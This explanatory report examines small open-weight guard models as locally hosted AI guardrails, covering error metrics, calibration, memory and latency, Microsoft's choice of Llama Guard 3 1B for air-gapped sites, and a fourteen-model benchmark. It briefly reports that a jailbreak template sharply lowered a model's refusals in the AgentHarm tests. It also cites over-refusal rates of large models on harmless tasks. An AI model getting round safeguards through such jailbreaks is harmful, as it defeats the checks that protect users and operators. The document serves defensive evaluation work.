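# Small open-weight models as locally hosted AI guardrails: detection quality, limited hardware and oversight

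## What guardrail models do and what limits them on local hardware

A guardrail checks what users send to an AI system, and what the system sends back, for unsafe content. A guard model usually does the checking. This is a language model, much smaller than the one it screens, whose only task is to label text safe or unsafe, often with the category of harm. The guardrail is the whole step, including the guard model, the cut-off score and what the system does with the label.

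Companies that sell AI over the internet can build such checks into the service. An organisation that downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters it can run on its own machines, has to add the checks itself. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanies two open-weight models, warns that some developers and enterprises will need extra safeguards to replicate the protections in the company's online service.

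Organisations keep AI on premises, on hardware they control, because of cost, latency and the need to keep data local, according to Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*. Some also have legal duties about where their data may go. A hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside chatbot also cannot use an outside moderation service to check them. Another reason is control over the rules. Pierre Stock of the French AI company Mistral, whom Ponak quotes in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, wants safety tools that "run where you run, governed by your policy". The most extreme case is an air-gapped site, which has no internet connection at all.

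Anyone hosting a guardrail locally faces three questions. How much harmful content does a small guard model detect compared with far larger ones? What happens when requests arrive faster than the hardware can check them, and does unchecked content pass (fail open) or stop (fail closed)? If nothing leaves the site, who notices when the guardrail goes wrong?

### The path of a request

Suppose an employee types a question into an internal assistant. An input check first screens the text for abuse, requests for personal data and jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass the main model's safety training. If the check flags the text, the system can refuse immediately without running the main model. Otherwise the main model writes an answer, and an output check screens that answer before the employee sees it, because a question that looks harmless can still produce a harmful answer.

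Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes this layout and adds that some products screen only the input or only the output, while a single guard model can also score both in one call. An input check can run alongside the main model, so the user may not notice any delay, but an output check may have to hold back text the main model has already written.

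### Fixed lists, written policies and general judges

The modern guard model dates from December 2023, when Inan, Upasani and colleagues adapted Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to the task in *Llama Guard* (2023). The moderation services of the time did not distinguish between a user's words and an assistant's, enforced one fixed policy each and ran only on their providers' servers. Llama Guard had separate instructions for prompts and responses, and anyone could download it. It covered six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, controlled substances, self-harm and criminal planning. It labelled each prompt or response "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, listed the violated categories on a second line.

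Many of Llama Guard's successors kept its fixed list of harm categories. Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, count 6 to 14 categories in the best-known families. An operator can write different categories into Llama Guard's prompt, but the list stays short. Training on a fixed list also means applying one definition of harm in every setting. *Shieldstral* (2026), the paper on Mistral's guard model of that name, gives the example of content that is suitable for a cybersecurity research tool but could do serious damage on a mental-health platform. Most existing guards would give it the same label in both settings.

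Shieldstral belongs to a newer group of guard models that take the operator's policy at run time. Each request contains an instruction about context and strictness, a yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the content to be checked. The operator can change the rule by editing the question, without retraining the model. Ponak, writing for the open-source safety non-profit ROOST, reports that the vast majority of open-weight safety models released in 2026 work from a supplied policy.

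Checking a text against several rules can take several queries, which adds computing time. Pitis and colleagues avoid this with a verifier that processes the shared text once, then branches to check each criterion separately. It checks 1,000 criteria in 1.81 seconds on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor. In October, *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) introduced PolicyLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that also scores several categories of a supplied policy in one pass.

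It is harder to establish whether such a model actually applies the policy. Ponak warns that it may do well on a benchmark because its trained-in judgement happens to match the tester's rules, then fail when an operator's rules differ from that judgement.

A general language model can also act as a guardrail with only a prompt, and is then called a judge. Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's two gpt-oss models a short instruction to return "safe" or "unsafe" in a set format. A judge needs no special training and can be given any written criteria, but it is often larger than a guard model and is not tuned for this decision.

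### Counting errors

Testers run a guardrail on texts that already have trusted labels and count four outcomes: unsafe texts flagged (true positives, TP), unsafe texts missed (false negatives, FN), safe texts flagged (false positives, FP) and safe texts passed (true negatives, TN). The standard measures are ratios of these counts.

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of unsafe texts that the guardrail flags. The false-negative rate is 1 − recall.
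- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of safe texts that it wrongly flags. Some testers report specificity, which is 1 − false-positive rate.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged texts that really are unsafe.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only when both are.

Precision alone can mislead because a guard that flags only a few blatant cases may score very well on it while missing nearly all the others. For this reason, *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that reason in writing, pairs precision with recall.

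Most verdicts are based on a score. Shieldstral's network produces a raw number y for the word "yes" and another, n, for "no". The safety score is exp(y) / (exp(y) + exp(n)), which falls between 0 and 1, and the model flags content that scores above a threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms, which a clinical tool might accept and a consumer chat product would not. Cruz Filho and colleagues give every harm category its own threshold, so an operator can be stricter about self-harm, for example, without changing the other categories.

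Adjusting a guard's threshold to limit false positives only works if its scores are spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examined a guard that writes out its reasoning and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. When false positives were held to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

Precision also depends on how common unsafe content is. If a guard has recall r and false-positive rate f, and a share p of all messages is unsafe, its precision is rp / (rp + f(1 − p)). The table shows the results for a guard with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate over 100,000 messages.

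| Unsafe share of traffic | Unsafe messages caught | Safe messages flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 39,600 | 560 | 98.6% | 0.94 |
| 7% | 6,300 | 930 | 87.1% | 0.89 |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% | 0.15 |

The top two rows match the mix in two public test sets that Artificial Analysis used: XSTest, a hand-written set with 200 unsafe prompts out of 450, and ToxicChat, real chatbot traffic of which roughly 7% is toxic. An internal assistant for accountants is probably much closer to the bottom rows, where most alarms are false even though the guard is the same. F1 also falls, so F1 scores from test sets with different mixes are not comparable. Recall and the false-positive rate carry over to a different mix if the texts are similarly difficult. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) argue in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* that evaluations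 should state precision together with the base rate they assume. They write about fraud by video and voice, but the same arithmetic applies to guard models.

Miss rates also need to be adjusted for how common each category of harm is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) observes that a 1% failure rate produces far more misses in a common category than in a rare one.

Calibration is how closely a guard's confidence scores match its accuracy. If a guard is well calibrated, about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of verdicts with similar confidence, weighted by bin size. The formula is ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|, where n is the number of verdicts in a bin and N is the total number of verdicts.

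*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how well nine guard models' confidence matched their accuracy on twelve benchmarks and found that the models tended to be overconfident. Even the lowest average calibration error was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses. WildGuard reached an F1 of 92.8% on jailbreak prompts but had a calibration error of 34.9%. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) finds that WildGuard and the newer Qwen3Guard are still among the strongest classifiers, but that their confidence estimates are less reliable than their labels.

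Poor calibration hurts most in a cascade, where a model that needs little compute decides the easy cases and passes the uncertain ones to a model that needs more, or to a person. When Na let a well-calibrated guard pass on the half of its cases where it was least confident, its error rate on the cases it kept fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. An overconfident guard would fail to pass on many of the cases it gets wrong.

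### Fitting the guard into memory

A model's parameters normally have to fit in the memory of the processor that runs it, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). The memory they need is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 GB. At 4 bits, or half a byte, one with 20 billion needs 10 GB. Published sizes sometimes look smaller because the developer counts a gigabyte as 2^30 bytes. For example, *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) lists the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 at 14.9 GB, which is the same 16 billion bytes.

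A model also needs working memory beyond what its weights take up. Most of the memory that grows with use is the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. The cache for gpt-oss-20b takes about 25 kilobytes per token at 16 bits per stored value, calculated from the architecture OpenAI describes. A 4,000-token conversation therefore needs about 100 MB, and 32 such conversations at once need about 3 GB. The 4-billion-parameter verifier of Pitis and colleagues would need about 8 GB for its weights at 16 bits, and it used just under 11 GB in total in their test with 1,000 criteria.

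The guard often shares its GPU with the model it screens. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80 GB card, but its file takes up about 65 billion bytes, leaving less than 20 GB for everything else. An 8-billion-parameter guard at 16 bits would take up most of that space and leave little working memory for either model. A site with one such card must use a smaller guard, compress the one it has, or buy more hardware.

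Compression usually means quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The 4-bit scheme of Fedorov and colleagues stores each weight as a whole number from −8 to 7 and multiplies it by a scale factor shared by a group of 256 weights. They trained the model with this rounding applied. They also removed some layers and nearly all of the output vocabulary, since a guard needs to output only about 20 different tokens. These changes shrank the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 from 2.8 GB to 0.4 GB. On Meta's internal English test, F1 rose from 0.899 to 0.904 and the false-positive rate fell from 9.0% to 8.4%. F1 also rose in Spanish and Portuguese, but it fell in Hindi and Indonesian. It fell furthest in French, from 0.939 to 0.873, while the French false-positive rate rose from 1.2% to 7.2%. Testing only in English would have missed these losses.

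Rounding a finished model's weights has less predictable effects. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three small chat models and found that one 4-bit copy continued more often into harmful content after a compliant opening, while another complied with jailbreaks 10.3 percentage points less often. A different 4-bit format changed neither model. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports minimal accuracy loss at 8 bits, but losses ranging from zero to 19.7% on multiple-choice questions at 4 bits. The model that best kept its accuracy on one of those medical tests also had the largest drop in its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Neither study tested guard models, but these are language models too, so an operator who installs a 4-bit copy has good reason to test that copy rather than rely on scores for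 the original.

Some models need much more storage than their speed suggests. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts per layer and uses four at a time. It uses only 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion parameters to process any one token, or 17.3% according to *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025), a study of what running the model requires. The computation is therefore closer to that of a 4-billion-parameter model. But the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to remain available.

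The memory rule is only a rough guide for the same model. The expert layers have about 19.1 billion parameters at 4.25 bits each, which take 10.2 GB. If the other 1.8 billion parameters stay at 16 bits, they add 3.6 GB, and the total of 13.8 GB agrees with the file size that OpenAI gives. That is over a third more than the rule's estimate of 10 GB, and OpenAI says the model needs at least 16 GB of memory to run.

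### One word or a page of reasoning

A language model reads a whole prompt in one pass through its network but writes its output one token at a time, with a further pass for each. A guard that writes c tokens of reasoning before its verdict therefore needs c + 1 passes in sequence, while a guard that answers immediately needs one. Caching makes the later passes faster than the first, so the actual ratio in time is smaller than c + 1, but it is still large. Na timed a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard for text and images at 10.12 seconds per verdict, with about 238 tokens written, and a 2-billion-parameter guard that writes nothing at 67.6 milliseconds.

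Those two guards differ in size and design as well as in reasoning. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, come closer to isolating how much written reasoning slows a guard. They trained a guard to imitate a reasoning guard but replaced the written reasoning with 32 learned placeholder tokens that the network processes in a single pass. The new guard ran 19.4 times faster on single requests and 10.9 times faster in batches of 50. Its F1 stayed within 1.5 points of the reasoning guard's in all nine comparisons.

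Written reasoning does have uses. In Na's tests, the reasoning guard did better on harmful prompts, mostly on those with images, and slightly worse on harmful responses. The reasoning also gives a reviewer an explanation to read, although it may not be what produced the verdict. When Na had the guard write its reasoning again from scratch, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed.

An average time per check hides the slow checks, so operators also look at latency percentiles. A P50 latency of 100 milliseconds means half of all checks finish within that time. P90 and P99 are the equivalent times for 90% and 99% of checks. On a shared GPU, a slow check also uses capacity that other requests are waiting for. Ponak notes that cost often determines whether an operator checks every call or only a sample. Coverage is the share of traffic that the guardrail examines, and recall figures from benchmarks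 don't apply to messages it doesn't examine.

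## Microsoft's choice of a guardrail for sites without internet access

Microsoft engineers chose Llama Guard 3 1B, a 1-billion-parameter guard model from Meta, for high-security, air-gapped sites that cannot reach a cloud moderation service. They explain the choice in *AI Guardrails Implementation in a Disconnected Environment*, a record in Microsoft's *Solution ADR Library*. The library collects architecture decision records, short documents in which engineers set out a technical choice, the alternatives and their reasons. The records come from customer projects, with the customers' names removed, and two reviewers check each one.

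The record has no date, although some others in the library do. It cannot be older than October 2024, when its main test set came out. It probably predates Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in April 2025, because it does not mention it. Records in this library can have the status of draft, proposed, accepted or deprecated, and this one presents the choice as settled.

### The options and their figures

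The engineers considered four options but reported error rates for only two, both from the Llama Guard 3 family.

| Model | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | P50 latency | P99 latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.61% | 19% | 0.02 s | 0.04 s |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.2% | 38% | 0.07 s | 0.11 s |

The Microsoft team ruled out the company's own cloud service, which they call Azure AI Safety, because it needs an internet connection. They also looked at fine-tuning Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, a small general model from Microsoft, but found its answers difficult to parse and its resource needs too high for an offline site. The objection about resources is odd because Phi-3.5-mini has 3.8 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as the larger Llama Guard model they tested.

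The engineers gave low latency as one reason for choosing the 1B model, but did not report the hardware, text length or number of simultaneous requests. A companion record, Microsoft's *Model Inferencing on Disconnected Windows Environments*, sets a target of under five seconds for a complete response. That target may come from a different project, but even the 8B model's P99 latency is only about 2% of it. The 1B model's lower memory use is a stronger reason to choose it, as its weights take up less than a fifth as much space as the 8B model's. The engineers left quantisation for later, and a site could now start from the 4-bit version that Fedorov and colleagues published in November 2024.

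### What the error rates mean for 10,000 requests

Suppose a site receives 10,000 requests and 1% of them are harmful. That makes 100 harmful requests and 9,900 safe ones.

| | Llama Guard 3 1B | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 81 | 62 |
| Harmful requests missed | 19 | 38 |
| False alarms | about 60 | about 20 |
| Precision | about 57% | about 76% |
| Total errors | about 79 | about 58 |

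The 1B model catches 19 more harmful requests and raises about 41 more false alarms, or roughly two for each extra catch. This is worthwhile if a missed harmful request does more than twice as much damage as a false alarm, which seems likely at a high-security site. But if only 0.1% of requests are harmful, the ratio rises to about 22 extra false alarms per extra catch. The engineers did not estimate how common harmful requests would be.

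In their notes, the engineers credit the 8B model with "higher accuracy" despite its higher miss rate. Whether that is true depends on the mix of safe and harmful requests. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, so false alarms affect it more than misses do when safe requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. At the reported rates, the 8B model makes fewer total errors when less than about 2.1% of requests are harmful. On a test set that is half harmful, the 1B model would be right about 90% of the time and the 8B model about 81%. The record contains no accuracy figure to show which mix the engineers had in mind.

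It is also unclear whether the 8B model is worse at recognising harm. It flagged fewer harmful texts and fewer safe ones, as would happen with a higher threshold. With a lower threshold, it might have matched the 1B model's recall at a similar false-positive rate, but we cannot tell from the engineers' figures because they reported only one pair of error rates for each model. The low recall is still surprising. According to Microsoft's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, Meta optimised the larger model for use with search and code tools, and the main test set consists of tasks for AI systems that use tools. The next section compares fourteen guard models and gives broader evidence on size and accuracy.

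### How many texts produced these rates?

The main test set was *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), which contains 110 malicious tasks for AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as web search and email. Each task comes in four wordings, for a total of 440 harmful prompts: detailed or open-ended, with or without a hint about which tool to use first. Each prompt has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. One harmful task is to find a forger on the dark web and order a fake passport, while its counterpart is to email a consulate about a lost passport.

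Microsoft's engineers list AgentHarm at 416 rows, fewer than the full set because its creators keep some tasks private. If the rows divide evenly, 208 are harmful and 208 harmless. The reported false-positive rates, such as 0.61%, don't fit those numbers, because one false alarm in 208 texts would be 0.48% and two would be 0.96%. A rate of 0.61% isn't possible out of all 416 rows either, since two errors would be 0.48% and three would be 0.72%.

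The smallest set of safe texts that fits both models' false-alarm rates has about 490 items. In a set of that size, the 1B model would have raised three false alarms and the 8B model one, so the 8B model's whole advantage on false alarms would come from two texts. The engineers may have added safe texts from their "golden dataset", a collection of examples with trusted labels that they used to look for false negatives, but they did not publish its size or contents.

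These error counts are too small to give precise false-positive rates. With three errors in 490, the 95% confidence interval for the 1B model's rate runs from about 0.13% to 1.8%. In the example above, that would mean anywhere from about 12 to 175 false alarms instead of 60. For the 8B model, one error in 490 gives a range from about 0.01% to 1.1%, which overlaps most of the 1B model's range.

The miss rates fit a set of 208 harmful texts, of which the 1B model would have missed 39 or 40 and the 8B model 79. The 208 prompts are only 52 different tasks, each in four wordings, and adding a hint about a tool hardly changes the text a guard model checks. If the texts are treated as independent, the miss rate ranges from about 14% to 25% for the 1B model and 32% to 45% for the 8B model, so the smaller model looks clearly better. In the worst case, where all four wordings of a task always get the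 same verdict, the ranges widen to about 11% to 32% and 26% to 52%, which overlap. Comparing the two models task by task would be more precise, but the engineers published only the totals.

The choice of test texts may matter more than their number. Fedorov and colleagues reported a 9.0% false-positive rate for the same 1B model on Meta's English test, about 15 times the 0.61% in Microsoft's record. If the site's safe requests resembled those in Meta's test, the guard would raise about 890 false alarms in 10,000 requests. Even with 81 correct catches, only about 8% of its alarms would be correct. Before relying on the 0.61% figure, a site should run the guard on a few thousand of its own harmless requests.

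Licences restricted the choice of test data. The engineers rejected ALERT, which has 44,000 rows, because its licence bars commercial use. They also rejected a set of 10,296 examples of prompt injection, the insertion of hostile instructions into a model's input, because they found no licence information. AgentHarm has a permissive licence but is about a hundredth the size of ALERT. With a hundred times as many independent texts, the margins of error would be about a tenth as wide.

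### Agent tasks as a test of a chat guard

Andriushchenko and colleagues built AgentHarm to test whether agents carry out harmful tasks. They gave agents 104 simulated tools and scored how much of each task an agent completed. Llama Guard doesn't use tools or carry out tasks, so Microsoft's engineers must have used the prompts only as texts to classify.

One strength of the prompts is that each harmful task has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, so a guard can't do well just by reacting to words such as "passport". Princeton HAL's *AgentHarm Benchmark*, a public leaderboard, gives refusal rates for some large models from 2024 on the same kind of pairs. Llama 3.1 405B refused 80.1% of the harmful tasks and 13.1% of the harmless ones, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 88.1% and 7.4%, and GPT-4o refused 47.2% and none. If Microsoft's figures hold up, a guard with 1 billion parameters separated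 harmful from harmless requests better than Llama 3.1 405B, a model about 400 times its size, did through its own refusals. The comparison is rough, since the safe texts in Microsoft's test may not be the same as the leaderboard's harmless tasks.

AgentHarm could understate or overstate how well the guard would work in a chat assistant. Models seem less likely to refuse harmful requests when they are worded as agent tasks. When Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote some of the tasks as ordinary chat requests, GPT-4o's refusals rose from 50.0% to 72.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 88.6% to 95.5%. If guard models react the same way, the 1B model would miss fewer than 19% of similar requests in a chat.

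However, the tasks are openly malicious by design. People who want to misuse an assistant often disguise their purpose, and a guard that misses almost a fifth of undisguised requests will probably miss more of the disguised ones. The engineers left tests of prompt injection for a later phase. AgentHarm found that adding a single jailbreak template to every task cut GPT-4o's refusal rate from 48.9% to 13.6%. It tested agents rather than separate guard models, but the result shows how far performance on plain requests can overstate protection against someone trying to bypass the safeguards.

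The test also left out several kinds of harm. Meta trained the 1B model on 13 hazard categories, according to Microsoft's *Llama-Guard-3-1B*. The AgentHarm rows in the decision record cover fraud, cybercrime, drugs, harassment, hate, disinformation, sexual content and copyright, but not the benchmark's violence, terrorism and self-harm tasks. Unless the golden dataset covered those harms, the engineers did not measure how well the guard detects requests about attacks or weapons, which presumably matter most to the operators of a high-security site.

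A site that runs agents needs to check more than the first prompt. AgentHarm's tasks require two to eight different tools, and an agent can do harm at any step, for example when it sends an email. The record has no results for checks on those steps.

### Moderation products that work offline

Microsoft announced an offline version of its moderation service before AgentHarm existed, and therefore before the engineers could have finished their record. Xing (2024), in *Announcing the public preview of Hybrid Azure AI Content Safety (AACS)*, described two products that the engineers do not mention. One is a set of containers, packaged programs that customers run on their own servers, with or without an internet connection. The other is a software library with a small built-in safety model for Windows PCs.

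The choice may have had practical reasons. The containers are still in preview and do not meet Microsoft's requirements for stability and support. Only customers who work directly with a Microsoft account team can register for the offline containers or the Windows library. Microsoft's general instructions for disconnected containers do not list content safety among the services that can run offline, and they require customers to pay for a year in advance.

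Restrictions on Docker, the software that runs the containers, may have been another obstacle. The disconnected site had such restrictions, according to the companion record on Windows machines, but they would not have ruled out the Windows library, which runs directly on the PC.

A site with an occasional connection could use the ordinary containers, but these report usage to Microsoft for billing every 10 to 15 minutes and stop answering requests after ten failed attempts to connect. A broken connection could therefore disable the guardrail within about two and a half hours, and the application would then have to either let content through unchecked or block it.

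The containers check text for sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm, at several levels of severity. They have no categories for fraud, cybercrime or drugs, so they would probably miss many AgentHarm tasks. But they cover violence and self-harm, which Microsoft's engineers may not have tested in Llama Guard. A separate container detects jailbreaks and hostile instructions hidden in documents. A site with enough hardware could run these containers alongside Llama Guard. Microsoft measured up to 130 requests per second on an Nvidia T4, an older and relatively small data-centre GPU, with an average latency of 50.4 milliseconds. On the much larger A100, the maximum was 360 requests per second, with an average latency of 8.7 milliseconds. These latencies were measured at full load, and the engineers gave no load for their Llama Guard figures, so the two sets are not comparable.

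An organisation making the same choice today could test more guards, including Shieldstral and PolicyLM. Llama Guard 4 checks images as well as text, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, but its 12 billion parameters need about 24 GB of memory at 16-bit precision. Commercial products include DynamoGuard On-Device, which runs on PCs with Intel Core Ultra processors, according to Intel's *Secure, Real-time AI Guardrails at the Device Level*.

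Someone has to carry updates into an air-gapped site, whichever guardrail it installs. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that running AI offline can delay patching and oversight. The security company F5 sells guardrails and attack tests for such networks. According to F5's *AI security for air-gapped networks*, the company adds more than 10,000 test attacks a month to its collection, and disconnected customers receive them in a transfer package.

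## Fourteen open guard models on one benchmark

Microsoft's engineers tested two sizes of one guard model and chose the smaller, which missed fewer harmful requests. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared fourteen open models, with 110 million to 20 billion parameters, on 79,331 English texts. A 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba caught the most unsafe content. The largest model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, missed three-quarters of the unsafe content.

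Harsh and colleagues, of the AI company Domyn, presented the paper at a workshop of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They conclude that larger guards are not safer, which would help an organisation with a single GPU. But their ranking depends heavily on how they labelled the texts and how they counted one model's answers. Tests with other designs find some gains from size.

### The texts and the results

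The texts come from four public datasets. RealToxicityPrompts supplied 67,521 of them (85%), BeaverTails supplied 11,553 human-labelled texts, and HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two collections of harmful requests, together supplied 257. Harsh and colleagues kept eight kinds of harm: violence, hate speech, harassment, threats, profanity, sexual content, self-harm and health misinformation. They dropped texts about cybercrime, weapons, terrorism, financial crime and privacy, so the ranking doesn't cover risks that many workplace assistants face.

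The table shows nine of the fourteen models. The last column follows from each model's recall and precision and from the numbers of unsafe texts (43,393) and safe texts (35,938).

| Model | Parameters | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 4B | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 8B | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 7B | 73.8% | 72.9% | 33% |
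| Granite Guardian | 8B | 68.8% | 76.8% | 25% |
| DuoGuard | 0.5B | 63.6% | 76.1% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 2B | 45.5% | 82.2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7% |
| MetaHateBERT | 0.11B | 15.8% | 65.4% | 10% |

A chart in the paper implies higher false-positive rates for most models than the paper's tables do. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the chart implies a rate of 21%.

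Harsh and colleagues rank the models by recall because they consider a missed harm worse than a false alarm. But a guard can raise its recall just by flagging more texts, and one that flagged every text would come first with 100%. Its F1 would be 70.7%, higher than eight of the fourteen models scored. If we instead rank the models by the average of recall and the share of safe texts passed, Nemotron leads with 73.0% and Qwen Guard drops to seventh with 68.9%, just behind the half-billion-parameter DuoGuard.

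If 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful, Qwen Guard would catch 84 of them at these rates and raise about 4,550 false alarms, too many for any organisation to work with. Ordinary office messages are probably much easier to recognise as safe than the texts in this test, so there should be fewer false alarms in practice.

### What the labels measured

RealToxicityPrompts contains sentences from web pages rather than requests to an assistant. Each sentence is split into an opening and a continuation. Perspective, Google's automatic toxicity scorer, rated both halves on several scales. Harsh and colleagues averaged the two halves' scores on each of seven scales and labelled the text unsafe if the highest average was above 0.5.

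All the safe texts and 73% of the unsafe ones have labels of this kind. The false-positive rates therefore measure how often a guard flagged web text that Perspective scored as acceptable. The guards may also have been given different text from Perspective. Harsh and colleagues note that they evaluated only prompts. If they mean the openings of the texts, half of each score came from text the guards were not given.

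Many of these texts are also close to the cut-off. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the labels of 37,513 of the 67,521 web texts from unsafe to safe. Qwen Guard's precision then falls from 89.9% to 43.1%, although its verdicts stay the same. Harsh and colleagues point out that the leading models rank in the same order by recall at every cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7. That answers the concern about the choice of cut-off, but the labels still depend on Perspective's scores.

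EthicalEye, a toxicity classifier with 270 million parameters, had an F1 of 67.4% on the web texts, ahead of WildGuard's 65.2%. But it caught only 7% of HarmBench's requests, while WildGuard caught all of them. A site that chose its guard model on the web texts alone might pick EthicalEye and let through nearly every request for violent instructions.

The two largest models also differ on plain harmful requests. Llama Guard 4 caught 92% of those from HarmBench and 93% of those from StrongREJECT, while gpt-oss-safeguard caught 81% and 83%. Several smaller guards did better than both, including Nemotron, with 99% and 100%. Qwen Guard caught everything in HarmBench but only 55% of StrongREJECT, where five other guards missed nothing. Neither dataset contains safe texts, so they can't show how many false alarms came with the high recall.

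Across the fourteen models, average recall was lowest for threats (43%), profanity (51%) and harassment (54%). It was highest for violence (71%) and for suicide and self-harm (78%, from only 173 texts). Most of the threats and profanity come from the web texts with Perspective's labels, and all the self-harm texts come from BeaverTails, so some of the difference between categories may be due to differences between the datasets.

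Developers also disagree about what counts as a violation. Nemotron's list of 23 categories includes profanity, and the model caught 85% of it. Llama Guard 4's list has no category for profanity or harassment, and the model caught 12% of the profanity and 19% of the harassment. Harsh and colleagues suspect that Llama Guard matches keywords instead of understanding meaning, but a guard that correctly followed its own list would get much the same scores. Because the lists differ, Cruz Filho and colleagues could not score other developers' guards directly against their own.

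Gpt-oss-safeguard caught only 11% of threats and 9% of profanity, even though it takes a written policy and Harsh and colleagues gave it policies for their categories. The wording of those policies may have been part of the problem, since the model does far better in other tests.

### Qwen Guard's third label

Qwen Guard is the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba also offers with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Qwen3Guard can label content "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", which means that its harm depends on the context. An operator has to decide whether to treat controversial content as unsafe, which *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines as strict mode, or as safe, which it defines as loose mode.

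Harsh and colleagues used the strict reading, reasoning that a live system must either block or allow each text. They also report that under the loose reading, recall falls from 84.0% to 46.75% and the model drops from first place to tenth. Precision rises from 68.8% to 89.1%, and the false-positive rate falls from 46% to about 7%.

By these figures, Qwen3Guard gave its third label, controversial, to about 30,200 texts, or 38% of the benchmark. About 53% of those texts had an unsafe label, slightly less than the 55% in the benchmark as a whole. Either the controversial label carries little information, or reasonable people would disagree about the texts near Perspective's cut-off.

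Qwen3Guard's loose mode allows a fairer comparison with gpt-oss-safeguard, because both then wrongly flag about 7% of safe texts. Qwen3Guard catches 46.75% of the unsafe texts, while gpt-oss-safeguard, which is five times the size, catches 24.9%. This is better evidence for small guards than the headline ranking, although it still mostly concerns toxic language on web pages.

Operators also have to choose the mode in software. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *qwen3 guard* describes a library with a setting that passes or blocks controversial content. If the library can't find a verdict in the model's output, it blocks the text. Harsh and colleagues left outputs without a verdict out of their scores, so their figures don't show how often an operator would get them.

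### Does size matter?

Harsh and colleagues correlated each model's recall with the logarithm of its parameter count and found r = 0.21 with p = 0.48. They call this an "inverse correlation", but a positive r means that recall rose slightly with size.

The correlation is too weak to show whether larger models do better or worse. With 14 models, r must be above about 0.53 or below about −0.53 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.36 to 0.67, so the data are compatible with either a substantial benefit from size or a moderate disadvantage. Removing only MetaHateBERT changes r to −0.13.

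The fourteen models differ in purpose and training as well as size. MetaHateBERT detects only hate speech. PoliteGuard classifies politeness, and Harsh and colleagues counted its "impolite" label as unsafe. GuardReasoner was trained to reason before answering, but they prompted it for a one-word verdict. This may have lowered its score, although *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) questions the common belief that reasoning improves a guard's decisions. DynaGuard's size is unclear because the main table lists it at 8 billion parameters, but the appendix names the 4-billion version.

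Comparing different sizes within one family removes many of these differences, and *TRACE* allows this for five families. Its 1,993 prompts are in English and Chinese, and 57% are unsafe. For each prompt, language models wrote their reasoning and then a final answer, and 18 guards judged the prompt, the reasoning and the answer.

| Family | Sizes | F1 on prompts | F1 on written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
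| Qwen3Guard | 0.6B and 8B | 85.5% and 88.4% | 71.8% and 75.7% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6B and 8B | 88.2% and 88.3% | 76.6% and 84.3% |
| PolyGuard | 0.5B and 8B | 83.5% and 91.2% | 65.9% and 82.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1B and 8B | 48.4% and 73.1% | 52.9% and 63.1% |
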